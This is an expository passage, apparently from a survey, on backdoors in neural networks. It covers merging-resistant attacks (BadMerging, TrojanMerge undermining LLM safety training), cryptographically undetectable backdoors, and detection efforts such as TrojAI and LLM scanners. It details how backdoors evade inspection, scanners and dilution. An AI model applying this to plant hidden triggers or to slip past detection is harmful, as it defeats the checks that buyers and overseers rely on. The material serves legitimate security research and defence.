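Merging weakens backdoors so much that some researchers have proposed it as a defence. *Here's a Free Lunch* by Arora, He and colleagues (2024), which Zhang and colleagues cite, recommends merging a suspect model with others to clean it and reports that existing backdoors didn't survive. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same when they merged six versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. Each version had been fine-tuned for a different task. A *BadNets* backdoor in the CIFAR-100 version worked on every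 triggered image before merging and on at most 5% afterwards.

### BadMerging: a trigger that works at any coefficient

Zhang and colleagues present BadMerging as the first backdoor attack designed for model merging. It gets around the dilution by using a different trigger, one meant to work across the full range of $\lambda$, because the attacker doesn't know its value.

At $\lambda = 0$, the merged model contains nothing from the attacker. The attacker therefore looks for a patch that already pushes most images into the chosen class in the public pretrained model, which is an adversarial example of the universal kind. At $\lambda = 1$, the attacker's fine-tuning has its full effect, so the attacker also trains a backdoor that responds to the same patch. For values in between, the attacker relies on a regularity that Zhang and colleagues observed. As $\lambda$ rises, the merged model's features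 for a triggered image (the numbers that CLIP compares with the class names) move gradually from those of the clean model to those of the backdoored one. Training therefore also requires random blends of the two to fall in the attacker's class:

$$F = p\,V_{adv}(x') + (1-p)\,V_{pre}(x')$$

$V_{adv}$ and $V_{pre}$ are the features from the attacker's model and the pretrained model, and $p$ is the random proportion.

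The table gives results for a target class in CIFAR-100, the attacker's own task. The last column covers five merging methods.

| Attack | Attack success before merging | Attack success after merging |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1–5% |
| Dynamic Backdoor, which also optimises its trigger | 100% | 5–28% |
| Optimised patch with a clean CIFAR-100 model | 0.5% | 11–52% |
| Blended training without the optimised patch | 100% | 2–22% |
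| BadMerging | 100% | 97–99% |

The patch covered 1% of the image. Average clean accuracy over the six tasks was within about 0.1 points of a merged model without the backdoor, so an acceptance test of clean accuracy would not have revealed it. Attack success fell from 100% with two merged models to 92.5% with eight, and by 8 to 10 points with a larger version of CLIP.

How much of this counts as a backdoor is debatable. When the buyer merged only the other five models using task arithmetic, the patch still worked on 96% of CIFAR-100 images. Adding a clean CIFAR-100 model reduced this to 18%, while adding the attacker's model instead raised it to 98%. So the attacker's model works partly by preserving a weakness that clean fine-tuning would have largely repaired. A buyer who removes the attacker's model would still have that weakness unless they replace it with a clean one.

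### Attacking another supplier's task

The attacker can also target a class from a task that someone else supplies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attacker contributed a CIFAR-100 model and an honest supplier contributed the traffic-sign weights, but the attacker still made the merged model label other traffic signs as "stop sign". This worked on 93% to 99% of triggered images, depending on the merging method. The attack is possible because all the suppliers leave CLIP's text component unchanged, so every model encodes the words "stop sign" in the same way. The attacker needs only the name of the class and a few pictures of it.

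This makes checking each model on its own task before merging much less useful to the buyer. The CIFAR-100 model has no traffic-sign class, so scanning all 100 of its labels would miss the attack's target.

Zhang and colleagues tested four defences on both the separate and the merged models and concluded that none was effective. The defences were Neural Cleanse, another scanner, fine-pruning and a method that screens inputs. Neural Cleanse gave an average anomaly index of about 1.2, well below its threshold, possibly because CLIP has similar weaknesses for many classes, so the attacker's label doesn't stand out.

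A buyer who merges models can leave out one supplier's model and compare the answers, which the buyer of a finished network cannot do. The published figures suggest that this would help only against attacks on another supplier's task. For a target class in a car-recognition task, the patch worked on 49% to 64% of images without the attacker's model and on 89% to 96% with it, so the two merged models would disagree on a substantial share of triggered images. For a target in the attacker's own task, the patch works almost as well without the attacker's model, so the two would nearly always agree on the wrong answer. To detect that attack, the buyer would have to compare against a merged model that includes an honest model for the same task.

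### Language models

*Merge Hijacking* (2025) extends these attacks from images to language models. According to a later paper, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), the attacker in *Merge Hijacking* fine-tunes a model to obtain a backdoor vector, a set of weight changes that carries the backdoor. The attacker then makes the vector sparse by setting many of the changes to zero, and adds it to the model that the buyer will merge. Particular words in the prompt trigger the backdoor. The later paper describes the success rates of this attack and BadMerging as high.

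Both attacks share a weakness, which is that the visible patch or unusual word has to appear in the input, where a filter can look for it. Several recent defences work this way. Input filters don't depend on how the buyer made the model, so they are among the few checks that merging doesn't complicate.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* proposes TrojanMerge, an attack that instead targets the safety training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. It plants components in the models so that merging them undermines this training. As the title suggests, the models seem safe until the buyer combines them. If the attack needs no special input, it isn't a backdoor in the sense used so far, and the merging itself acts as the trigger.

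Models that are harmless separately can produce new behaviour when merged. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each, $u$ and $v$, turns an input $x$ into $uvx$. Both weights are 0 in the pretrained model. One supplier changes $u$ to 10 and leaves $v$ at 0, and another changes $v$ to 10 and leaves $u$ at 0. Each model outputs 0 for every input, so testing either one alone could not reveal anything. Averaging their weights gives $u = v = 5$, and the merged model outputs $25x$. TrojanMerge uses a different method, but the example shows why testing each model separately isn't enough to clear the merged one. Dilution gives no protection here, because the behaviour didn't exist before the merge.

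### Adapters

Full copies of a large language model are bulky, so people often share only an adapter, a small file of changes to a base model that the buyer already has. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter with 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$ has 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. Public hubs distribute both adapters and complete models.

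A buyer who uses a single adapter normally adds it at full strength, so nothing dilutes a backdoor in it, and ordinary data poisoning may be enough for the attacker. A buyer who combines several adapters computes

$$W' = W + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i A_i$$

This is the same merging formula, with $B_i A_i$ as the task vector. Small coefficients should therefore weaken an ordinary backdoor, as they did in CLIP, and an attacker could try to make the backdoor survive them, as BadMerging does. Zhang and colleagues merged complete image encoders, so it is hard to predict from their results how well that would work here.

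Inspecting the network's structure reveals little in either case. Once the software has added $BA$ to $W$, the matrix has the same shape as before. Unlike someone who downloads a complete model, the buyer of an adapter gets a file that contains all the supplier's changes and nothing else. If the base model is trustworthy, the buyer can examine those changes without subtracting a trusted copy. It is still difficult to tell a malicious change from the legitimate ones made in the same training. The buyer should inspect adapters before combining them, because their sum no longer shows which supplier made which change.

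The way the software combines them matters too. If it averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices of two adapters separately and then multiplies the averages, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2 + B_1 A_2 + B_2 A_1\right)$$

Each supplier's contribution shrinks to a quarter instead of a half, which dilutes a backdoor further. But the last two products mix one supplier's matrix with the other's, and neither supplier trained or tested them. They don't exist until the buyer combines the adapters, so only a test of the combined model can show what they do.

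## Cryptographic backdoors and the limits of inspection

Scanners missed many of the backdoors described so far, but a better scanner might have found them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used tools from cryptography to prove that in some settings a supplier can build a backdoor that no feasible test would find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that hires a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. With a secret key, the supplier can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and could sell this service to applicants. The key can produce a different small change for each input, whereas the trigger in *BadNets* was one fixed patch.

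### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a network. Honest training with a specified algorithm gives a network $h$, and the attacker's algorithm gives a network $\tilde h$ together with a key. Both algorithms make random choices, so each can produce many different networks. A tester $A$ examines one network and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies

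$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \leq \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\varepsilon(n)$ must shrink faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other inverse power of $n$. An efficient tester that flags 30% of backdoored networks therefore also flags almost exactly 30% of honest ones, so its verdict is useless for telling them apart.

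This guarantee has two main versions. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs, like the customer of a hosted model. White-box undetectability covers testers who have the network itself, including every weight. The white-box guarantee is much stronger, since someone with the weights can also run any query.

### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues lead up to their first construction with a simpler backdoor based on a checksum. The attacker divides the input's numbers into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each, which sets whether the group must contain an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. The backdoor activates only if every group meets its condition. An input meets all $n$ conditions by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, but the attacker can meet them by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However,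 anyone who reads the secret bits from the weights can activate the backdoor too.

A digital signature scheme fixes this. The signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key $vk$. Anyone can use $vk$ to check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The backdoored network treats its input as some ordinary content $w$, one bit $b$ and a string $\sigma$, and computes

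$$\tilde h(w, b, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^b & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, b) \\ h(w, b, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker activates the backdoor by setting $b$ to the desired answer and replacing $\sigma$ with a signature, which changes at most $n + 1$ bits. The network contains only $vk$.

A tester can't find this backdoor by querying the model, because $h$ and $\tilde h$ give different outputs only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and finding such an input would require forging a signature. The proof works for any classifier whose input has room for a signature, and it assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

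Having the weights doesn't help anyone forge a signature either, so trigger inversion must fail on this backdoor, however good the search. Seeing earlier triggered inputs also doesn't help an observer make new ones, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

Someone who reads the architecture could still find the backdoor. The signature check runs beside the benign network, as TrojanNet's detector does, and a final component chooses between their outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check in their general construction. They expect a second version, whose check needs only four layers, to look more like an ordinary trained network, but they couldn't prove that its backdoor is hidden. This version uses sine functions and on/off neurons, which would be conspicuous in a ReLU classifier. An inspector who found the check could delete it without learning how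 to make a trigger.

Fine-tuning is less promising. The check outputs zero on every input the buyer has, so in most natural versions its weights have zero gradients, as the silent ReLU neurons did in the fine-pruning tests. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it. The rebuilt network outputs the majority vote of three copies of the original. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and every gradient is zero. But the proof uses neurons with on/off outputs, and a buyer who noticed the three identical copies could extract one and fine-tune it.

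### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction adds nothing to the architecture. It applies to random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for training networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never trains them, so it learns only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

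Each $g_i$ is a list of independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the buyer's data and changes only the way it draws the $g_i$. The attacker first picks a secret list of numbers $k$, most of them zero, and then draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to the input activates the backdoor, because

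$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x + k) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

For example, if $g_i \cdot x + b_i$ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If $g_i \cdot k$ is 3.5, adding it brings the sum to 3.6 and the cosine to −0.81. The same reversal happens in every hidden neuron, so the total changes sign and the classification flips. Because all the hidden neurons take part, the network has no separate trigger detector for an inspector to isolate or prune.

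The numbers in each $g_i$ look like ordinary Gaussian draws unless the inspector measures them along the direction of $k$, where they cluster into evenly spaced bands that researchers call Gaussian pancakes. An inspector who doesn't know $k$ must solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which is to tell such hidden bands from plain Gaussian noise. Earlier work proved that an efficient solution would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and they base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on that belief. If they are right, no efficient scanner can detect this backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

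The backdoor is less useful to the attacker than this guarantee might suggest. The same $k$ works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find $k$ by subtraction. The change also isn't always small. If $k$ has $s$ nonzero entries, its length is $2\sqrt{s}$, so the attacker alters each affected number by about 2 on average. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's.

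Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar attack on networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The attacker slightly increases the variance of the random weights along a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding a multiple of the key to an input raises the neurons' average output above the network's threshold, which can turn a negative answer into a positive one but not the reverse. The proof relies on a different assumption, the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

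In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier version with two standard numerical libraries. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean networks. This supports the claim that the attack is practical, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack is undetectable. Undetectability requires that no efficient algorithm can tell the networks apart, and the researchers ran only a few statistical tests and didn't attempt to reproduce the lattice proof.

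### Why the proofs don't cover ordinary deep networks

The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues are narrower than their conclusion that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The signature theorem covers every classifier, but only against testers who can't read the weights. The theorems for testers with full access cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random, untrained weights.

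The white-box proofs start from a known random distribution for the honest weights, which the attacker's weights must imitate. But deep networks normally train all their layers, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pretrained network's weights. Further training could also disturb the planted random values, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive it.

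The theorems also show only that some backdoors are undetectable. They don't cover backdoors that a supplier makes by poisoning the training data or attaching a TrojanNet. And because they describe what happens as $n$ grows, a buyer can't use them to work out how large a particular network has to be before detection becomes infeasible.

For the networks they cover, these results also limit tests for adversarial examples. Suppose a buyer has an efficient test that never certifies a network as robust if it has adversarial examples. The test must reject $\tilde h$, in which every input has an adversarial example. But no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde h$ from the honest network $h$, so the buyer's test must also reject nearly all honest networks, even if they are perfectly robust.

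Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the idea to modern classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues use the problem behind the ReLU construction to give a result for pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that its backdoor withstood several defences applied after training. Earlier attacks offered the same kind of evidence, which doesn't rule out a better defence.

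### Obfuscated networks

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals little about how it works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) uses a form called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

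This isn't enough by itself, because a backdoored network computes a different function from an honest one. A standard cryptographic argument addresses this difference in two steps. Suppose the network contains a check that scrambles part of the input into a much longer string and compares the result with a stored string. If the stored string is random, almost certainly no input can pass the check, so the network computes the honest function and obfuscation hides the check. If the attacker instead stores the scrambled version of a secret, they can use the secret to pass the check, but no efficient test can distinguish the stored string from a random one.

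The resulting backdoor is undetectable even to testers who have all the weights, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But "undetectable" here means indistinguishable from a network that an honest supplier trained and then also obfuscated. A buyer who expected an ordinary trained network would notice the obfuscation and could refuse the network. Bogdanov and colleagues also call these constructions far from practical.

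### A random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must multiply a list of $n$ whole numbers by a random Gaussian matrix $A$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training must leave $A$ unchanged. Training can change the later layers, as long as they don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between their inputs.

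The attacker picks a random list $z$ of +1s and −1s and draws each row of $A$ so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. Then

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

and the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$. Most backdoors make a small change to the input have a large effect, whereas this one makes a large change have almost none. An attacker could use it to make a system treat two quite different inputs as a match.

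Even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester, because nearly every honest random matrix already has lists like $z$. There are $2^n$ candidates, and some of them almost cancel by chance. The attacker differs only in knowing one of them, and finding one from $A$ alone is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. The attacker's matrices still differ slightly from honest ones on average. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best tester would flag backdoored networks more often than honest ones by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is ten percentage points for a layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100.

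| Construction | Networks covered | Testers it defeats | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One random hidden layer with cosines | Efficient, all weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One random hidden layer with ReLUs | Efficient, all weights | Planted clique is hard |
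| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks that an honest supplier would also obfuscate | Efficient, all weights | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |
| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Any, all weights, apart from a small advantage | None |

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender who can recognise triggered inputs as they arrive may not need to judge the network in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and picks a function that misbehaves on it. The defender receives the function and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger.

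If functions of that kind are easy to learn from examples, the defender can use the delivered function to label many ordinary inputs, learn a new function from those labels, and compare the two functions' outputs on each incoming input. The trigger was random, so it almost certainly wasn't among the examples, and the new function won't have the backdoor. If the outputs differ, the input is suspicious.

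Christiano and colleagues found that with unlimited computing power, defending against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can in principle represent such functions, though ordinary training wouldn't necessarily produce one.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoning can't install a cryptographic backdoor. Suppose an attacker trains a network on 10,000 inputs labelled as triggered or not, and the network then responds correctly to new triggers. The network must have learned the trigger's rule from the labels, so a defender with 10,000 similar labelled inputs could learn it by running the same training. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too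 hard for the attacker to install by poisoning.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to train on, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. The hard version multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and applied a similar test to the remainder. Both sides' models then stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised much of their training data.

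This result concerns reconstructing a trigger's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which buyers normally lack. Kaneko also tried to get examples by trigger inversion, which worked reasonably well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings. But the search targeted a known malicious response, and a buyer might not know which response to look for.

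The proof suggests a difference between poisoning and model injection. A supplier who writes weights directly can install a check for valid signatures that a network could never learn from poisoned data.

### Controlling the randomness

If a backdoor is provably undetectable, a buyer can't find it in the finished network, but can still prevent the supplier from planting it or change how the network is used.

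A backdoor is easiest to prevent when it depends on the choice of random values. A buyer who orders a network based on random Fourier features could draw the hidden weights itself, send them to the supplier, and check that the delivered network contains exactly those weights. The same would work for the random first layer in the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest instead that the supplier could prove it drew the values fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly.

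The buyer would also have to verify the rest of the training, or the supplier could put a backdoor elsewhere. The cryptographic proofs that Hong and colleagues proposed could do this, but they would take considerably more computation than the honest training. They also help only when the buyer specifies the training algorithm. If the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computers, the supplier chooses the algorithm, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

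### Altering inputs and combining outputs

Another approach is to blur the input. Assume that the network's output is a number between −1 and 1. Instead of using $h(x)$ directly, the buyer adds random Gaussian noise to $x$ many times and averages the results. If $\bar h$ is this average and $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the noise, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\rho}\,\|x - x'\|$$

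A small change to the input can therefore have only a small effect, whatever the supplier has hidden in $h$. More noise gives more protection but makes the network less accurate. If the inputs are spread evenly over some region and the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average error grows by up to $2L\rho\sqrt{d}$ for inputs of $d$ numbers.

Noise gives only modest protection in the paper's own example. With 10,000 input numbers and an initial error of 0.1, noise that could triple the error guarantees only that changes of length up to about 0.065 have little effect on the output. The key for the random Fourier features is much longer, with a length of at least 2. Real networks may tolerate more noise than the theorem assumes, and the buyer can measure how much, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger change.

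The signature backdoor looks more fragile, because changing a single bit normally invalidates a signature. For example, a bank that rounded every requested loan to the nearest hundred would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker could add an error-correcting code, which lets the network recover the signature from a damaged copy.

Goldwasser and a different group of colleagues take the idea further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which asks whether a buyer can remove a backdoor without ever looking for it. Their starting point is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

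$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

using $P$ for all three operations. All three are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so the user repeats the calculation with new values of $u$ and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the chance of a wrong result is about 1% at most. The user never learns which inputs $P$ gets wrong. An attacker who had corrupted $P$ for one particular pair of numbers would gain little, because the user almost never submits that pair directly.

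The same trick works for any task in which the correct answer for one input can be worked out from the correct answers for random inputs. For example, if the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, then $f(x) = f(x + u) - f(u)$ for a random input $u$, and a buyer could use this to check or replace a suspicious prediction. There is no obvious equivalent for tasks such as recognising a stop sign.

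## The TrojAI programme and later scanners: how often detection works

Most of the evidence on ordinary backdoors, as opposed to the carefully designed cryptographic ones, comes from small tests that researchers ran on their own attacks or scanners. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to measure detection on a larger scale and more independently, and NIST ran the tests. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

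### How the tests worked

In the scenario, a buyer outsources training and then runs an automated check on the delivered model. For the first image rounds, the test team pasted traffic signs onto street photographs, added a coloured polygon to some of the images as the trigger, and changed the labels of those images. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others were colour filters covering the whole image. The team also trained the models on correctly labelled images with the trigger in the wrong place or on the wrong class of sign, so that the polygon alone wouldn't activate the backdoor.

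The team trained each model from scratch where it could. Each of these models started from different random values, which made their weights harder to compare. Language models were too expensive to train this way, so the team fine-tuned public ones. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds from image classifiers in June 2020 to language models in April 2024, with text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and simulated navigation agents in between.

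Developers received a set of models labelled clean or backdoored. The first image round supplied 1,000 models, and the first language-model round only 12. NIST kept two further sets secret. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on the secret sets (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*). The detector returned a probability $p$ that each model was backdoored.

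NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy:

$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reported that several teams also met the target on the second secret set, so they hadn't just tuned their detectors to the first. But confident mistakes raise cross-entropy sharply, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of finding more backdoors. The programme therefore switched to AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

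### How weights can give a backdoor away

Weight analysis can detect a backdoor without finding a separate trigger detector. One TrojAI method looks only at the last layer of a classifier, where the score of class $r$ is

$$s_r = \sum_j W_{rj}\,a_j + b_r$$

The activations $a_j$ come from ReLUs, so they are never negative. An ordinary class needs a high score only on its own kind of image. If the trigger works on any image, the attacker's class must also score highest on every other kind when the trigger is present, and training tends to achieve this by giving row $r$ of $W$ unusually many positive weights. The method sums each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. For sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the result is 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. If the last sum were 1.4, the result would be 0.25.

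Other methods train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones using summaries of their weights. These include each layer's average, spread and extreme values, and its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer can stretch its input in different directions. Reordering the neurons changes none of these summaries. The classifier needs only some consistent difference between the two groups, so in principle it can work even when every neuron serves both the backdoor and the benign task. Such detectors can also be fast, and one checked a whole round of PDF malware classifiers in about ten minutes.

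This method requires many labelled examples, and it produces a probability with no trigger to confirm it. Detection is also harder in large models. In one comparison that held the dataset and trigger type fixed, accuracy fell as the networks grew, probably because a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes spread over more weights.

### Trigger inversion at scale

Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that the buyer can test, and the final report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS were far too slow for object detectors, which consider many possible boxes and classes in each photograph. They took about 50 hours per model, and the object-detection round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a competing team's scanner, first tries to change the class of every box at once, then concentrates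 on the boxes that respond most. It finished in a few hundred seconds.

False alarms were a persistent problem because networks without backdoors can have natural weaknesses that resemble them. A network might learn to associate cows with grass, and a patch that exploits this shortcut can look like a trigger. Ex-Ray is designed to filter out such cases. It looks for a small set of neurons that distinguish two classes, meaning that swapping their activations between images of the two classes also swaps the predictions. If a reconstructed trigger works through mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural weakness. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of scanners based on ABS by 17% to 41%.

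### Results by type of model

The table gives the best AUC that the final report lists for each approach. The trigger inversion column includes some related methods that test how a model responds to altered inputs without reconstructing a trigger.

| Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | not listed | 0.91–0.93 |
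| Text models, five rounds, 2021–22 | 0.77 (one round) | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

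Neither approach is better in every case. The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks, because the test set contained only 12 models and their backdoors were unusually easy to find, as explained below.

### Unfamiliar architectures and triggers

The two object detection rounds show how much a weight classifier depends on the example models it is trained on. A simple linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 in August 2022, when the round used two architectures and one dataset. In February 2023, when the architectures and datasets were more varied, its best version scored 0.56, barely better than guessing, while the AUC of trigger inversion fell by only 0.03 between the rounds.

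Rearranging neurons also makes a classifier that compares weights position by position less accurate. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the linear method's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers trained from random starting weights. But sorting discards each weight's position, and that information is useful when all the models descend from the same pretrained network. On one such group of image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

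NIST also ran detectors from three early image rounds on models from each other's rounds. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. The fourth round was a harder test of unfamiliar triggers. In *Round4 Is Now Live*, TrojAI (2020) announced subtler triggers, several triggers in one model, and triggers that worked only under certain conditions. Another team's later detectors did better on the other rounds, so experience with more kinds of backdoor seems to have helped.

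Detectors sometimes work even when the trigger or environment is unfamiliar. On small classifiers of clothing images, the sorted method reached an AUC of up to 0.99 even when its training examples contained a different trigger from the test models. A detector for navigation agents scored 0.99 in one simulated environment and 0.98 in another without adjustment. It measured how small changes in the agent's observations affected its decisions, and backdoored agents showed too little aversion to danger in both environments.

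Architecture made little difference to detection accuracy when the detectors had been trained on models with the same architectures. NIST estimated the effect at about half a percentage point in the fourth image round. Backdoors were harder to find in models that responded less reliably to the trigger. These estimates are based on about 300 models, which cover only a tiny fraction of some 900 million possible combinations of settings, so they may miss combinations on which the detectors fail.

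### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a search can change a pixel slightly but not a word. Several scanners look for other traces of the backdoor instead.

Memorisation is one such trace. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The poisoned model had seen it so often that, given the first word, it always supplied the other two. A team from SRI, a research institute, scored how strongly the model linked one piece of text $x$ to another $y$:

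$$\text{MS}(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The score is high if the model assigns the pair a much higher probability than the two pieces' separate probabilities would suggest. Flagging models with unusually high scores gave a perfect AUC.

BAIT, from the group that developed ODSCAN, searches for the attacker's chosen response, not the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model write a fixed sentence, adding the first word of that sentence to an ordinary prompt tends to make the model write the rest, whatever the prompt was about. BAIT tries every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible start and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable across many prompts. In tests on 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods.

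Both methods work better when the backdoor uses fixed wording. The TrojAI organisers decided that such backdoors were too easy to find, so they moved on to models that answer the question correctly and then drift into advertising a made-up product. The advertisement changes with the question, so there is no single sentence to recover. This helps explain why the final report describes language models as an unsolved "security crisis" despite the perfect scores.

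Scanners can also look for signs of a backdoor in a language model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a small set of attention mechanisms in backdoored models concentrated on the trigger, but only when the input contained it. A scanner therefore has to generate candidate triggers before it can use attention to confirm one.

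Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reconstructs triggers from memorised training examples and unusual attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, where the output varied. It offers no guarantee of detection and may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors trained to respond only to the exact trigger.

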